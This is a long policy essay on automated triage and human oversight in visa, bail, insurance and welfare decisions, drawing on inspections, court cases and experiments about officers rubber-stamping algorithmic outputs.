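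Automatic approval makes undeserving cases more common in the visa queue left for officers. In an experiment with 22 students, researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of them, and those students became less likely to call a dot blue. By analogy, officers who see more undeserving applicants would refuse fewer borderline ones, and the error rate in the queue would fall.

In another experiment, closer to office work, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 research proposals, each about 25 words long. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones. The researchers did not test an increase in the share of unethical proposals, so the evidence on increases, which is what matters for the queue, comes from the experiment with dots.

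In another version of the dot experiment, the researchers told some students to judge the same colour the same way each time and offered some of them a chance to win $10 for consistency, but the shift still occurred. Canada tries to stop triage from influencing its officers by instructing them, and this result is a reason to doubt that instructions alone can keep officers' standards steady.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback could explain much of the disagreement. They repeated the dot task online and analysed results from 51 people, who each did it once with immediate feedback on every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the search experiments, and more when they didn't, as Levari and colleagues had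 found.

This happens because people correct for the problem they notice. Without feedback, they notice that they seldom answer "blue", suspect that they have become too strict and loosen their standard. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. Withholding feedback does not always have this effect. In a second experiment with shapes, people who had first worked with feedback did not loosen their standard when it stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who shifted their standard with feedback but not without it.

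Visa officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so a large move towards refusal is less likely than the search results alone would suggest, and the lack of feedback may even favour leniency. But the feedback they do get is probably one-sided. The department may learn of a visitor who overstays, while a wrongly refused applicant usually stays at home, and no record shows that he would have left on time. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. An office that told its officers only about wrong approvals could similarly push them towards refusal.

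None of these experiments closely resembles visa work. Their participants mostly pressed a key within seconds, with no legal criteria to apply and no applicant to harm. An officer may have bank statements and a travel history to read, and must give reasons for a refusal. Clear criteria should limit any shift, but a requirement as vague as whether a visitor will leave gives an officer almost as much room for judgment as participants had in classifying a purplish dot. Officers may also infer something from the system's failure to approve a file, and the experiments don't test this influence, which is separate from the mix of cases.

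It would be hard to justify officers becoming stricter or more lenient once automatic approval has removed the easy files. If the system sorts by information that is also in the file, removing those files does not change how likely any remaining applicant is to deserve approval, so the same file should get the same answer regardless of which other files the officer read that morning.

The office could lower the share of cases that officers ought to refuse by returning some automatically approved files to the queue, but bringing it down from 49% to 40% would mean returning about 14,400 of the 40,000. For medical screening, Lyu and colleagues suggest a method that takes less work: inserting a few cases with known answers and giving immediate feedback on those. They caution that nobody yet knows how well such occasional feedback works.

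### Automatic release in Kentucky

Kentucky applied a form of the approvals-only rule to people in jail after an arrest. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in automatic release for people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, if their risk scores were low enough. They left jail without bail or a judge's involvement. A judge still decided everyone else's case and could require money for release.

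Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimated the programme's causal effects, which hardly anyone has done for a system of this kind. She compared eligible and ineligible people in the same 99 counties before and after the programme began. If the two groups would have followed the same trend without the programme, any extra change among the eligible people was due to it.

The programme cut the time eligible people spent in jail by about 42%, or about 21 hours per person. The share who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. New arrests rose by an estimated 0.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. For each additional missed court appearance, eligible people as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

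These benefits were large because judges had been strict with the easy cases. Before the programme, they released only 19.8% of eligible people without any form of bail. Albright estimates that 6.5% of the people whom the programme spared from bail missed court as a result. Based on court attendance alone, she classes the decisions that judges would have made about the other 93.5% as too harsh. Judges did have some success in choosing whom to release, since the people they used to release without bail were about half as likely to miss court as those whom the programme added.

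Kentucky therefore differs from the version of the visa example in which officers wrongly refused only 1% of easy applicants. Its courts wrote the eligibility rules themselves instead of deriving them from what judges usually did. A model that selected groups that judges almost always released without bail would probably have missed most of the people who benefited. An approvals-only system can correct officers' excessive strictness only if its rules are more generous than their past decisions.

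The study also provides some evidence about the cases left for judges. About 21% of all cases met the eligibility rules, so judges lost many of their easiest cases, but Albright found no sign that they became harsher towards the rest. Among ineligible people, the distributions of bail amounts and hours spent in jail changed little.

This is the best evidence here that automatic approval need not make people harsher, but it is weaker than her main results. The ineligible cases were her comparison group, so she had no other group to show how judges would have treated them without the programme. Judges might have been growing more lenient for some other reason, which could have cancelled out a harsher response to the programme. They also knew the eligibility rules, so they could see why a case had reached them, while an officer who receives a file from a secret triage system has more reason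 to guess why it was sent.

### Checking approvals that nobody reviewed

Automatic approvals can be wrong too, and officers never see most of these mistakes. An office can look for them by having experienced staff assess a random sample of approvals. Suppose the visa office checks 300 of its 40,000 automatic approvals and finds no errors. If 1% of the approvals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). Finding no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or 400 wrong approvals.

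As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is at most about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. To show that no more than about 40 of the 40,000 approvals were wrong, the office would need to check about 3,000 of them at random and find no errors.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result of the check. If 1% of the approvals are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 297 deserving applicants and 3 undeserving ones. Reviewers who wrongly refuse 10% of deserving applicants will reject about 30 of the 297. If they also catch all 3 real errors, 11% of the approvals will appear wrong instead of 1%. The office should therefore have a second reviewer assess every rejected file without knowing the first result. Reviewers who know that the system approved a file may instead approve it too readily. The office can reduce this risk by mixing the sample into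 ordinary work, as the UK's benefits department does with its control cases for advances.

A single sample also gives little information about each group. About 89 of the 300 approvals would belong to first-time visitors. If 2.5% of their approvals were wrong, the sample would still contain none of these errors about one time in ten. The office would do better to draw 300 approvals from each group.

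For the same effort, a sample of refusals would reveal more about how officers treat the queue. Suppose they correctly refuse 90% of undeserving applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of deserving ones. About 31 of 300 randomly chosen refusals would then be wrongful. If officers wrongly refused 20% of deserving applicants instead, the number would rise to about 56, and careful reviewers would probably notice the difference.

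## Whether officers decide refusals or only sign them

Checking a sample of refusals shows how many were wrong, but not how officers reached them. An officer can read a file carefully and still misjudge it, or correctly refuse an application without reading it. Outsiders seldom see officers at work, so they have to infer whether officers are rubber-stamping refusals from the time spent on each case, how often staff depart from the system's sorting, the wording of refusals and the results of reviews.

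By these measures, some people do sign refusals without deciding them, most clearly doctors at the American insurer Cigna. But British visa officers approved nearly half of the visit applications that a computer had rated high risk.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Time per case is convincing evidence that officers only sign refusals when the time is extremely short, since nobody can read a bank statement in two seconds. Longer times are inconclusive because an officer who spends ten minutes on a file may have made up his mind in the first minute. Averages can also mislead. If an office spends one minute on each of 80 easy files and six minutes on each of 20 hard ones, the average is two minutes, although each hard file received three times that.

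If staff never depart from the system's sorting, either the sorting is perfect or they are not checking it. Frequent departures show that staff can disagree with the system, but not that they do so in the right cases, since an officer who decided by coin toss would disagree with it half the time. Where the system never recommends refusal, as in Canada, the useful figure is how often officers approve cases that the system did not approve.

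Standard wording on its own is weak evidence that an officer only signed a refusal, since a hundred people who forgot the same document can fairly be refused in the same words. A letter that contradicts the file is much stronger evidence. An officer who had read that an applicant had savings would be unlikely to write that she had none, though he might have pasted in the wrong paragraph.

The share of refusals overturned on review depends on who asks for a review and how good the reviewers are. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, a report by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration on the Home Office's internal reviews, warns that this share indicates the quality of decisions only if the reviews are sound and dissatisfied applicants consider them an effective remedy. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 people, 200 ask for a review and 100 win. That 50% success rate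 is almost no evidence about the other 9,800 refusals, because those applicants may have accepted a fair decision or given up on an unfair one.

### Green, amber and red

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium risk or red for high risk. Officers decided every application, but they could see the rating, so their decisions are evidence of whether people will approve an applicant whom a computer has marked as doubtful.

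ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) describes the tool as a series of yes-or-no questions that drew on data about past immigration abuses. The table shows what officers in Croydon did with visit visa applications in January and February 2017. The last column assumes that an officer worked seven and a half hours and exactly met the daily target.

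| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 18 minutes |

Officers approved about 3,100 red applications in two months, so they were not refusing them automatically. They still refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. The tool may have identified real differences between applicants, or the rating may have made officers more suspicious. The refusal rates are consistent with either explanation.

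For settlement, which covers people moving to the UK to live, officers approved 72.22% of red applications and only 62.5% of amber ones. These groups may have been too small to show whether officers ignored the colours. The inspectorate did not give the number of applications, but 13 approvals out of 18 and 5 out of 8 would produce these percentages.

The Home Office also made it harder to depart from the rating than to follow it. To approve a red application, an officer needed a manager's approval, which could be oral but which the manager had to justify in a note. A red rating did not trigger the same requirement for a refusal. ICIBI's later report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, found that officers also needed a manager's approval to refuse a green application if checks had found nothing adverse. Each colour therefore had a default outcome, which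 was refusal for red applications, even those from honest applicants.

Officers approved red applications or refused green ones more than 3,600 times in the two months. That was about 88 decisions per working day, enough to strain the five managers in Croydon who reviewed them. A busy officer could avoid this review by refusing a borderline red application. Nobody measured how often this happened, but it may explain part of the 51% refusal rate.

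The colours also influenced managers, at least when they had to defend a decision. Managers told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk, but when inspectors later disputed particular decisions, the managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions. This is better evidence of automation bias than the refusal rates, because the managers were treating the rating as a reason for a decision that was supposed to be based on the file.

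In October and November 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 visit visa decisions a day, or just over three minutes each. ICIBI thought this left even an experienced officer little time to consider the evidence. Senior managers replied that the office had borrowed some decision makers and that staff may have worked slightly longer days. If the count of working days left out the borrowed staff, the true average time per decision was longer. The average also covers both easy and hard cases, including a "super green" group that officers were expected to decide at 100 a day.

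The refusal letters provide firmer evidence of carelessness. Inspectors found 71 of 256 refusal notices unsatisfactory. Officers had refused one family visitor on the grounds that the visitor could not afford the trip, despite undisputed evidence of £24,000 in savings. In six refusals, officers wrote that there was no evidence of income when the applicants had supplied it, and in two refusals they assessed applicants' circumstances in countries where the applicants had never lived or claimed ties.

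One applicant was a delivery driver in Israel whose employer, a large soft drinks company, was taking 700 employees and family members to the UK as a bonus. The Home Office contacted the company, which confirmed everything he had said. An officer then refused him, partly because he had no evidence beyond the company's letter of his income or the company's ability to pay for the trip. The Home Office reversed the decision after the inspectors objected, but by then he had missed the trip. The company later withdrew its offer to pay for another trip, and the Home Office refused him again.

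Someone had checked this application, but the officer who refused it did not use the result. Requiring a person to make any refusal decision did not help the driver, and requiring a person to make inquiries first would not have helped either.

Inspectors disputed 16 of the 99 visit visa refusals they sampled during their visits to the two offices. The Home Office reversed six, agreed to reassess seven and maintained three. These results are more informative than an ordinary rate of successful reviews, because the inspectors chose the files themselves and did not rely on applicants to complain. The errors are good evidence that officers refused people carelessly. They are weaker evidence that the streaming tool was the cause, because the report does not break them down by the colour the tool assigned.

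### Approvals that nobody examined

The inspectorate's evidence of rubber-stamping was strongest for green applications, which officers nearly always approved. Of 40 approvals sampled at Croydon, 25 had incomplete or generic notes. Thirteen had almost the same text, in which officers wrote that they had considered the applicant's circumstances but did not mention any of them. Staff said they were following local instructions to copy and paste this text. The Home Office denied that any local guidance existed.

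By August 2019, officers were approving 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa and 55% of red ones. In its 2020 report, the inspectorate was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. It was less sure that they assessed every green application on its merits, given the daily targets and limited checking, according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, a legal news article on the report.

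If officers were approving green applications without examining them, an approvals-only system could have taken over that work with little loss of scrutiny. Applicants rated amber and red would have benefited if the Home Office had then let officers spend the time saved on their cases. But officers who routinely approve whatever the computer marks green also learn to trust its ratings, and may come to trust its red ratings too. Staff in all four offices that inspectors visited for the 2020 report had some concerns about over-reliance on the tool and a loss of skill in assessing risk.

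The Home Office's checks were poorly designed to detect this. Managers had to review decisions that departed from the rating, but those that followed it received only general quality checks, which Croydon's managers said they had no time to do. An officer who followed every rating would therefore have been less likely to be reviewed than one who thought about each case. The inspectorate later recommended a review system covering all three colours, according to the Home Office's formal response.

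### Routing by complexity

The Home Office suspended the streaming tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove brought a legal challenge. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and that its feedback loops could lead to further discriminatory decisions. Its replacement sorts visit visa applications into complex and non-complex and sends them to officers of different grades. A low-risk applicant might have travelled to the UK before, have a steady job and plan a short, affordable trip.

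As chief inspector, Neal (2023) reported on the replacement routing system in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. His team examined 100 applications and was completely satisfied in 81 that there was no evidence the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written in their notes that they took the routing into account. Officers explained that they were expected to include this standard line, and the Home Office said it was needed to show that an officer of the correct grade had decided the case.

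The 81% figure is reassuring but weak evidence, because an officer swayed by the word "complex" would be unlikely to write that down and might not know it. The 19 notes are also weak evidence that the label influenced decisions, since the officers were copying a template. In interviews, several officers said they paid no attention to the routing, which is consistent with the files. One manager thought the new labels affected decisions less than the old colours, when "red was refuse and green was issue". That is plausible, because "complex" is a milder word than "high risk", but the inspectors did not test it by hiding the label from some officers.

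The incentives remained. For one nationality, the published policy was to send applications that matched a risk profile for extra checks before an officer decided them. A manager told inspectors that this made too much work, so officers at that office now looked at the applications first. They could refuse an application without the checks, but had to send it for checking if they wanted to approve it. A senior manager had approved the change.

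An approvals-only rule is supposed to ensure that refusals get more care than approvals, but this office took less care when refusing the applicants it suspected most. A check that confirmed a job or a bank balance could have saved an honest applicant from refusal, but officers would run one only for applicants they already wanted to approve.

Junior officers at the same offices faced the opposite incentive. They decided non-complex applications and passed any they did not approve to a more senior officer, so in effect they too worked under an approvals-only rule. Their target was 40 to 50 decisions a day, and applications they passed on did not count towards it. A junior officer who was behind therefore had a reason to approve a doubtful case. Senior officers, with a target of 25, had a reason to finish each case in the quickest way, which for the suspected nationality was refusal.

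Applicants whose cases were referred also waited longer. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, two-thirds of those that junior officers referred took more than 15 working days, compared with 7.5% of those that stayed non-complex. In Liverpool, the junior officers never learned what happened to the cases they referred, so they could not tell whether their doubts were justified.

### When refusals become cheaper to write

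Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a tool called Chinook that displays information from applicants' files in a spreadsheet and has helped officers produce the notes that explain refusals. Unlike the triage systems, Chinook does not sort applicants by a prediction. IRCC calls it a processing aid that is not powered by AI and "does not make or recommend decisions on applications".

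That reply answers the charge that a computer is refusing people, but Chinook could affect refusals without recommending any. Suppose an officer opens the file of Suresh Rao, the first-time visitor from the earlier example, and after four minutes doubts that he will go home. Checking his employment and family ties would take six more minutes and settle the doubt in his favour. Recording an approval takes one minute, and writing reasons for a refusal takes eight.

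The officer can refuse Suresh at once in 12 minutes, or check and approve him in 11, so being careful takes no extra time. If a tool cuts the time for writing reasons to one minute, refusing at once takes five minutes, while checking and approving still takes 11. The officer's opinion of Suresh is the same as before, but a hasty refusal now saves six minutes.

The tool could also help applicants. Saving seven minutes on each of 100 refusals would free enough time for more than 100 six-minute checks. Whether officers make those checks depends on their targets, because a manager who sees that refusals take less time may expect more decisions. Slow writing was a crude safeguard, since it would also have discouraged officers from refusing people who should have been refused. Its only real advantage was that officers had to look at the file again to write about a particular applicant, which they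 don't have to do to choose a ready-made sentence.

Cassandra Fultz, of the firm DF Immigration, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals whose only stated reason is that the purpose of the visit "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the evidence. The same sentence could be sent to a wedding guest or a tourist, so the applicant cannot tell what to correct in a new application. It does not prove that the officer skipped the evidence, and Fultz thinks it hardly matters whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. Courts that have reviewed refusals prepared with Chinook are also concerned with the reasons given.

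In the same article, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed pointed to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, a category that includes visitors and students. The article does not give the figures, the period they cover or what the department counted as reviewing. It also reports no answer from IRCC on this point.

The claim is credible, given that officers in Istanbul averaged about three minutes, but it is not established. Even if it is correct, the figure may be an average over all applications, including those whose eligibility the system had already approved. If the system leaves officers only a one-minute check on 70 of every 100 files, they could spend four minutes on each of the other 30 and still average under two. Four minutes is not long to assess someone's travel history, finances and family ties,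 but that is a different complaint. IRCC could settle the matter by publishing the median time separately for approvals and refusals.

Ziaie Moayyed also argued that once a file is flagged as high risk, officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. Among thousands of cases, she has seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times. Officers may rarely see such flags, or they may seldom write them down.

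### A refusal based on someone else's duties

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. IRCC said her job duties did not match the Canadian experience she had claimed. But the refusal letter listed duties that were not hers, according to an advice column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that summarised the Toronto Star's original report.

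Moving2Canada (2026), a commercial advice site, reported that the letter disclosed the department's use of generative AI "to support application processing" and stated that an officer had reviewed the decision. Many people took the case as proof that AI had invented the duties. New Canadian Media, also relying on the Star, described a review assisted by generative AI that "fabricated details".

The same site reports that the letter referred to a completely different occupation code from the one on Adé's application. Canada uses these codes to define the duties of each occupation, so a wrong code could have led to the wrong duties. An AI tool might have chosen the code or made up the duties, but a person could have caused a similar mistake by typing the wrong number. The published accounts show that the letter was wrong and that the department had used AI somewhere in the process, but not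 that AI produced the error.

For the question of rubber-stamping, the origin of the error matters less than that the officer did not catch it. An officer who compared the letter with the application would have noticed that the occupations differed. A careful reader could hardly have missed this, because the occupation was the only ground for refusal that the accounts mention. This is strong evidence that human review failed in this case, but one case cannot show how often officers sign such letters.

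It also conflicts with what the department told its minister that month. In a briefing note dated 12 February, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada wrote that it did not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same note lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. The department may regard summarising a file as separate from supporting a decision. But an officer who reads only the summary would be relying on it to decide, and would have no other evidence if it were false.

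### Denials signed by doctors

American health insurers have long worked under something like an approvals-only rule. Computers can approve claims freely, but state laws and insurers' own policies generally require a doctor to be involved before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary. The best-known evidence on whether doctors review the claims they deny is Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's (2023) ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

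Cigna's system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system put the claim in a batch for a doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The doctors must have signed nearly all of the denials without opening the patients' records, because they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Even if they had decided the easy cases quickly to leave time for the hard ones, spending three minutes on just one claim in a hundred would have taken more than the total time.

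Cigna replied that the process was a simple way to match codes, did not use AI, and applied to common, relatively inexpensive services. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that doctors could correct and resubmit their claims. This limits the harm but does not answer the criticism. Patients may still have to pay for tests they have already had, and if matching codes is enough to justify a denial, the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of medical judgement.

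A low rate of appeals would not have exposed the practice. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. A company that judged its denials by the number of appeals could have concluded that 95% were correct.

Several states have since tightened their laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make denials based on medical necessity, and forbids insurers to leave them to AI. A rule about who must deny a claim would not by itself have stopped Cigna, whose doctors were licensed. Arizona's legislature went further in 2025 by requiring the medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Reviews averaging 1.2 seconds would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but a regulator would need the timing data to notice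 them.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in January 2026 that is due to run until the end of 2031. In six states, private companies use AI and other tools to check requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The technology can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that it does not qualify for payment.

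The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment. Unlike visa offices, they therefore have a financial interest in refusals, although Medicare also adjusts their payments for quality. Total savings would be a poor measure of success because a wrongful denial saves as much as a correct one. Better measures are how many requests clinicians approve that the technology did not, how long clinicians spend on the requests they deny, and how many denials in a random sample independent doctors would reverse.

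### Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

In the cases above, the computer's sorting, the targets and the rules all acted together. Experiments can isolate the effect of the advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants used a prediction to help them make a decision about teachers' contracts. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Other information in the file contradicted the prediction.

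In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. A third study with 1,345 civil servants had the same result. This null result is narrow because people might still have deferred too much to both, and an officer who signs whatever a colleague recommends is also rubber-stamping.

The second study also found that people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, they may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

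*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, less encouraging experiment, in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were free to disagree with the AI, and did, but they followed a discriminatory system about as often as one designed to be fair. A healthy rate of disagreement is therefore not proof of good oversight.

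The most realistic evidence comes from a court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering nearly 1,900 arrests, which Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a computer's assessment of the risk that the person would miss court or be arrested again. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. A judge who blindly followed good advice would have improved, so the result suggests that the advice was unhelpful, the judge already knew most of it, or the judge made little use of it.

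Small changes to a reviewer's task can affect decisions more than the advice does. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. The participants were not officials deciding visas, but the Home Office had created a similar imbalance by requiring officers to get a manager's approval before granting any red application.

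None of these experiments reproduces a system like Canada's, in which the officer receives no advice to refuse. The lack of an approval might influence officers less than an explicit warning, but it might also be harder to resist because it gives them no stated reason to question.

### Green's objection and the possible repairs

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, thinks offices should not rely on human oversight unless they can show that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies then do harm because they make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the staff who sign the decisions.

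IRCC's assessment of its work permit tool is an example of the reasoning Green criticises, because it relied on officers making the refusals but did not measure how they make them. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review the case before the agency went ahead.

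Green's argument is strongest against rules like the one Cigna followed, which specify only who signs. It is weaker in one respect against the approvals-only rule, because Green is mainly concerned with people who must catch an algorithm's mistakes, and an officer under this rule can decide a file from the beginning without knowing what the algorithm found. Offices can arrange this by hiding the system's output, mixing in random cases and requiring specific reasons.

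Some evidence supports hiding the output. The staff who review Universal Credit advances without seeing the risk score were not refusing referrals automatically. But the department did not compare them with staff who could see the score, so nobody knows how much hiding it helped. Home Office managers, however, told Neal that they wanted officers to see why an application had been routed, because an officer who does not know about a pattern of forged documents may approve an application that contains them.

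An office could get most of both benefits by showing officers the output only after they have made an initial judgment. Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated court cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. When the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately if they had committed to an answer before seeing its advice. A visa officer could record a provisional decision on Suresh, then see any specific fraud warning and explain any change of mind.

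Random cases make it possible to measure rubber-stamping, as the Universal Credit figures show, but they may not prevent it. The department has not compared staff who receive control cases with staff who do not. An officer who knows that some of his files were chosen at random has less reason to suspect each one, but if only one file in fifty is random, he may reasonably ignore the possibility.

The evidence on specific reasons is the most discouraging. The Home Office had told officers to keep the reasons for refusal relevant to the applicant and the evidence, but inspectors still found more than a quarter of the notices unsatisfactory. Managers who reviewed decisions often missed the errors. A form that made officers identify the document supporting each reason might work better than an instruction. The officer who refused the delivery driver would have had to look for a document that contradicted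 the driver's employer, and there was none. An office could test such a form by assigning it to some officers at random and having experienced staff decide a sample of refusals from both groups again, without knowing which officers had used it.

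## Harmful outcomes that are not counted as refusals

Danielle Johnson, a school kitchen assistant and single mother, lost about £300 of Universal Credit in one month when a computer recalculated her award. She remained a successful claimant, with no refusal, so a better refusal form would not have helped her.

People can also lose out when an agency suspends a payment, cancels something it had granted, closes a case because the person did not respond, or takes too long to decide. A government can let computers do all of this and still truthfully promise that only a person refuses. If it counts only refusals, these losses will not appear in its figures.

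### Two paydays in one month

The Department for Work and Pensions recalculates each Universal Credit award every month. The month, called an assessment period, runs from the date on which the claimant first became entitled, so one person's may start on the 3rd and another's on the 28th. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the department, and a computer works out the award. For a parent in 2017, the formula was

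award = maximum award − 63% × (wages received in the period − work allowance)

The work allowance is the amount a parent can earn before the benefit starts to fall. For a single parent who also received help with housing costs, it was £192 a month.

Johnson's employer paid her on the last banking day of each month, and her assessment period began on the last day of the month. She received her November wages on 30 November 2017 and her December wages on Friday 29 December, because 31 December was a Sunday. According to the High Court's *Johnson & Ors v SSWP* (2019), the department counted both wages in one assessment period and none in the next.

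The table applies the formula to her usual wage of £472 and her maximum award of £953.85. Both figures come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

| Wages counted | First award | Next award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £777.45 | £777.45 | £1,554.90 |
| Two, then none | £480.09 | £953.85 | £1,433.94 |

The higher second award makes up for most, but not all, of the fall. Johnson loses £120.96, which is 63% of the £192 allowance that she could not use in a period with no recorded wages. Someone with her pay dates lost this amount four times in 2018, a total of £484, close to the £500 a year she described to the court.

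The swings did more damage than the loss. The department pays Universal Credit in arrears, so the low award arrived in a month when the claimant had only one wage to live on. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant who brought the case with Johnson and two other mothers, received more than £1,000 in some months and £139 in another. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank. Claire Woods wanted to become an occupational therapist, but gave up looking for the hospital experience she needed because the health service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead, where the employer agreed to pay her in the first week.

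Johnson asked the department to reconsider her award, and an official replied that the calculation was "stated in Law and cannot be changed". The department could have said that a person had confirmed the result, but the official believed she had no power to change it. Johnson's employer would not move her payday either. Woods tried closing her claim and starting again on a different date, but the department linked the new claim to the old one and kept the same assessment period.

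The High Court ruled in January 2019 that the department had misread its own regulations, and that they allowed it to adjust the figures when two months' wages arrived together. The Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2020. It held that wages count in the period when the claimant receives them, partly because the scheme relies on a computer to do the calculation without an officer judging which month's work each payment was for.

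The claimants won anyway, on a ground that courts rarely accept. The Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the minister not to make an exception for people in their position, meaning that no reasonable minister would have struck that balance. The department's barrister had accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary and served no policy. The problem was also easy to foresee, since the dates of weekend month-ends are known decades ahead.

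The department's main defence was the cost of changing the software. One official said rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and another said many hundreds of millions. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, so a rebuild would have cost between about £86 each, which is less than Johnson lost in one bad month, and thousands of pounds each. However, the judges did not believe that fixing the problem required rebuilding the whole system.

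Regulations that took effect on 16 November 2020 let the Department for Work and Pensions act when two wages fall in the same assessment period. It can move one to another period so that each counts only one wage, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020). The change applies to people paid by the calendar month. Someone paid every four weeks receives 13 wages a year, so at least one of the 12 assessment periods must still contain two.

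A double payday could also reduce an award to zero. In a case that reached the Upper Tribunal (2023), the department had decided four times in 2020 that a claimant's Universal Credit entitlement was £0.00. A lower tribunal upheld those decisions, but the Upper Tribunal set them aside as unlawful. In each of those months the claimant was no better off than a refused applicant, but would not have appeared in a count of refused claims.

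### Suspended while staff check

The Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments automatically when its fraud-detection software flagged a Universal Credit case. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs in January 2024 that the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend," he said, as quoted in the Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*.

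A spokesperson told the magazine that staff had always made the final decision on whether there was fraud or error. That can be true throughout the period when the computer was stopping people's payments, because a suspension comes before the final decision.

Suspensions continued after the automatic ones ended. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told the Big Issue that review teams sometimes suspend a claim for months, even while the claimant is sending in the evidence the team asked for. He added that claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension, because the department has not decided to close the claim.

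This gap arises because Universal Credit is supposed to protect claimants through formal decisions. If the department wants to change an award, it must make a new decision that the claimant can identify and dispute, as Mears and Howes explain in *You reap what you code* (2023), a study for the Child Poverty Action Group. During a suspension, the claimant gets no money and has no new decision to dispute, whereas a refused claimant can at least appeal.

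Thunder's account does not establish how often suspensions last for months, and a charity is likely to see the worst cases. But even a short suspension can do harm that back payment does not repair. Suppose the department suspends an honest claimant's £900 monthly award for two months, then pays her the full £1,800. The department's accounts will balance, but by then she may have borrowed at high interest or received an eviction notice.

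Payment suspensions are common in Australia. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people can lose their payments if they do not complete required tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The welfare campaign body ACOSS (2025) counted 1 million payment suspensions in a year. The Antipoverty Centre, another campaign group, cites government data showing 618,000 suspension notices from July to September 2025. These figures may be consistent, because people may be able to fix the problem after receiving a notice and before losing any money.

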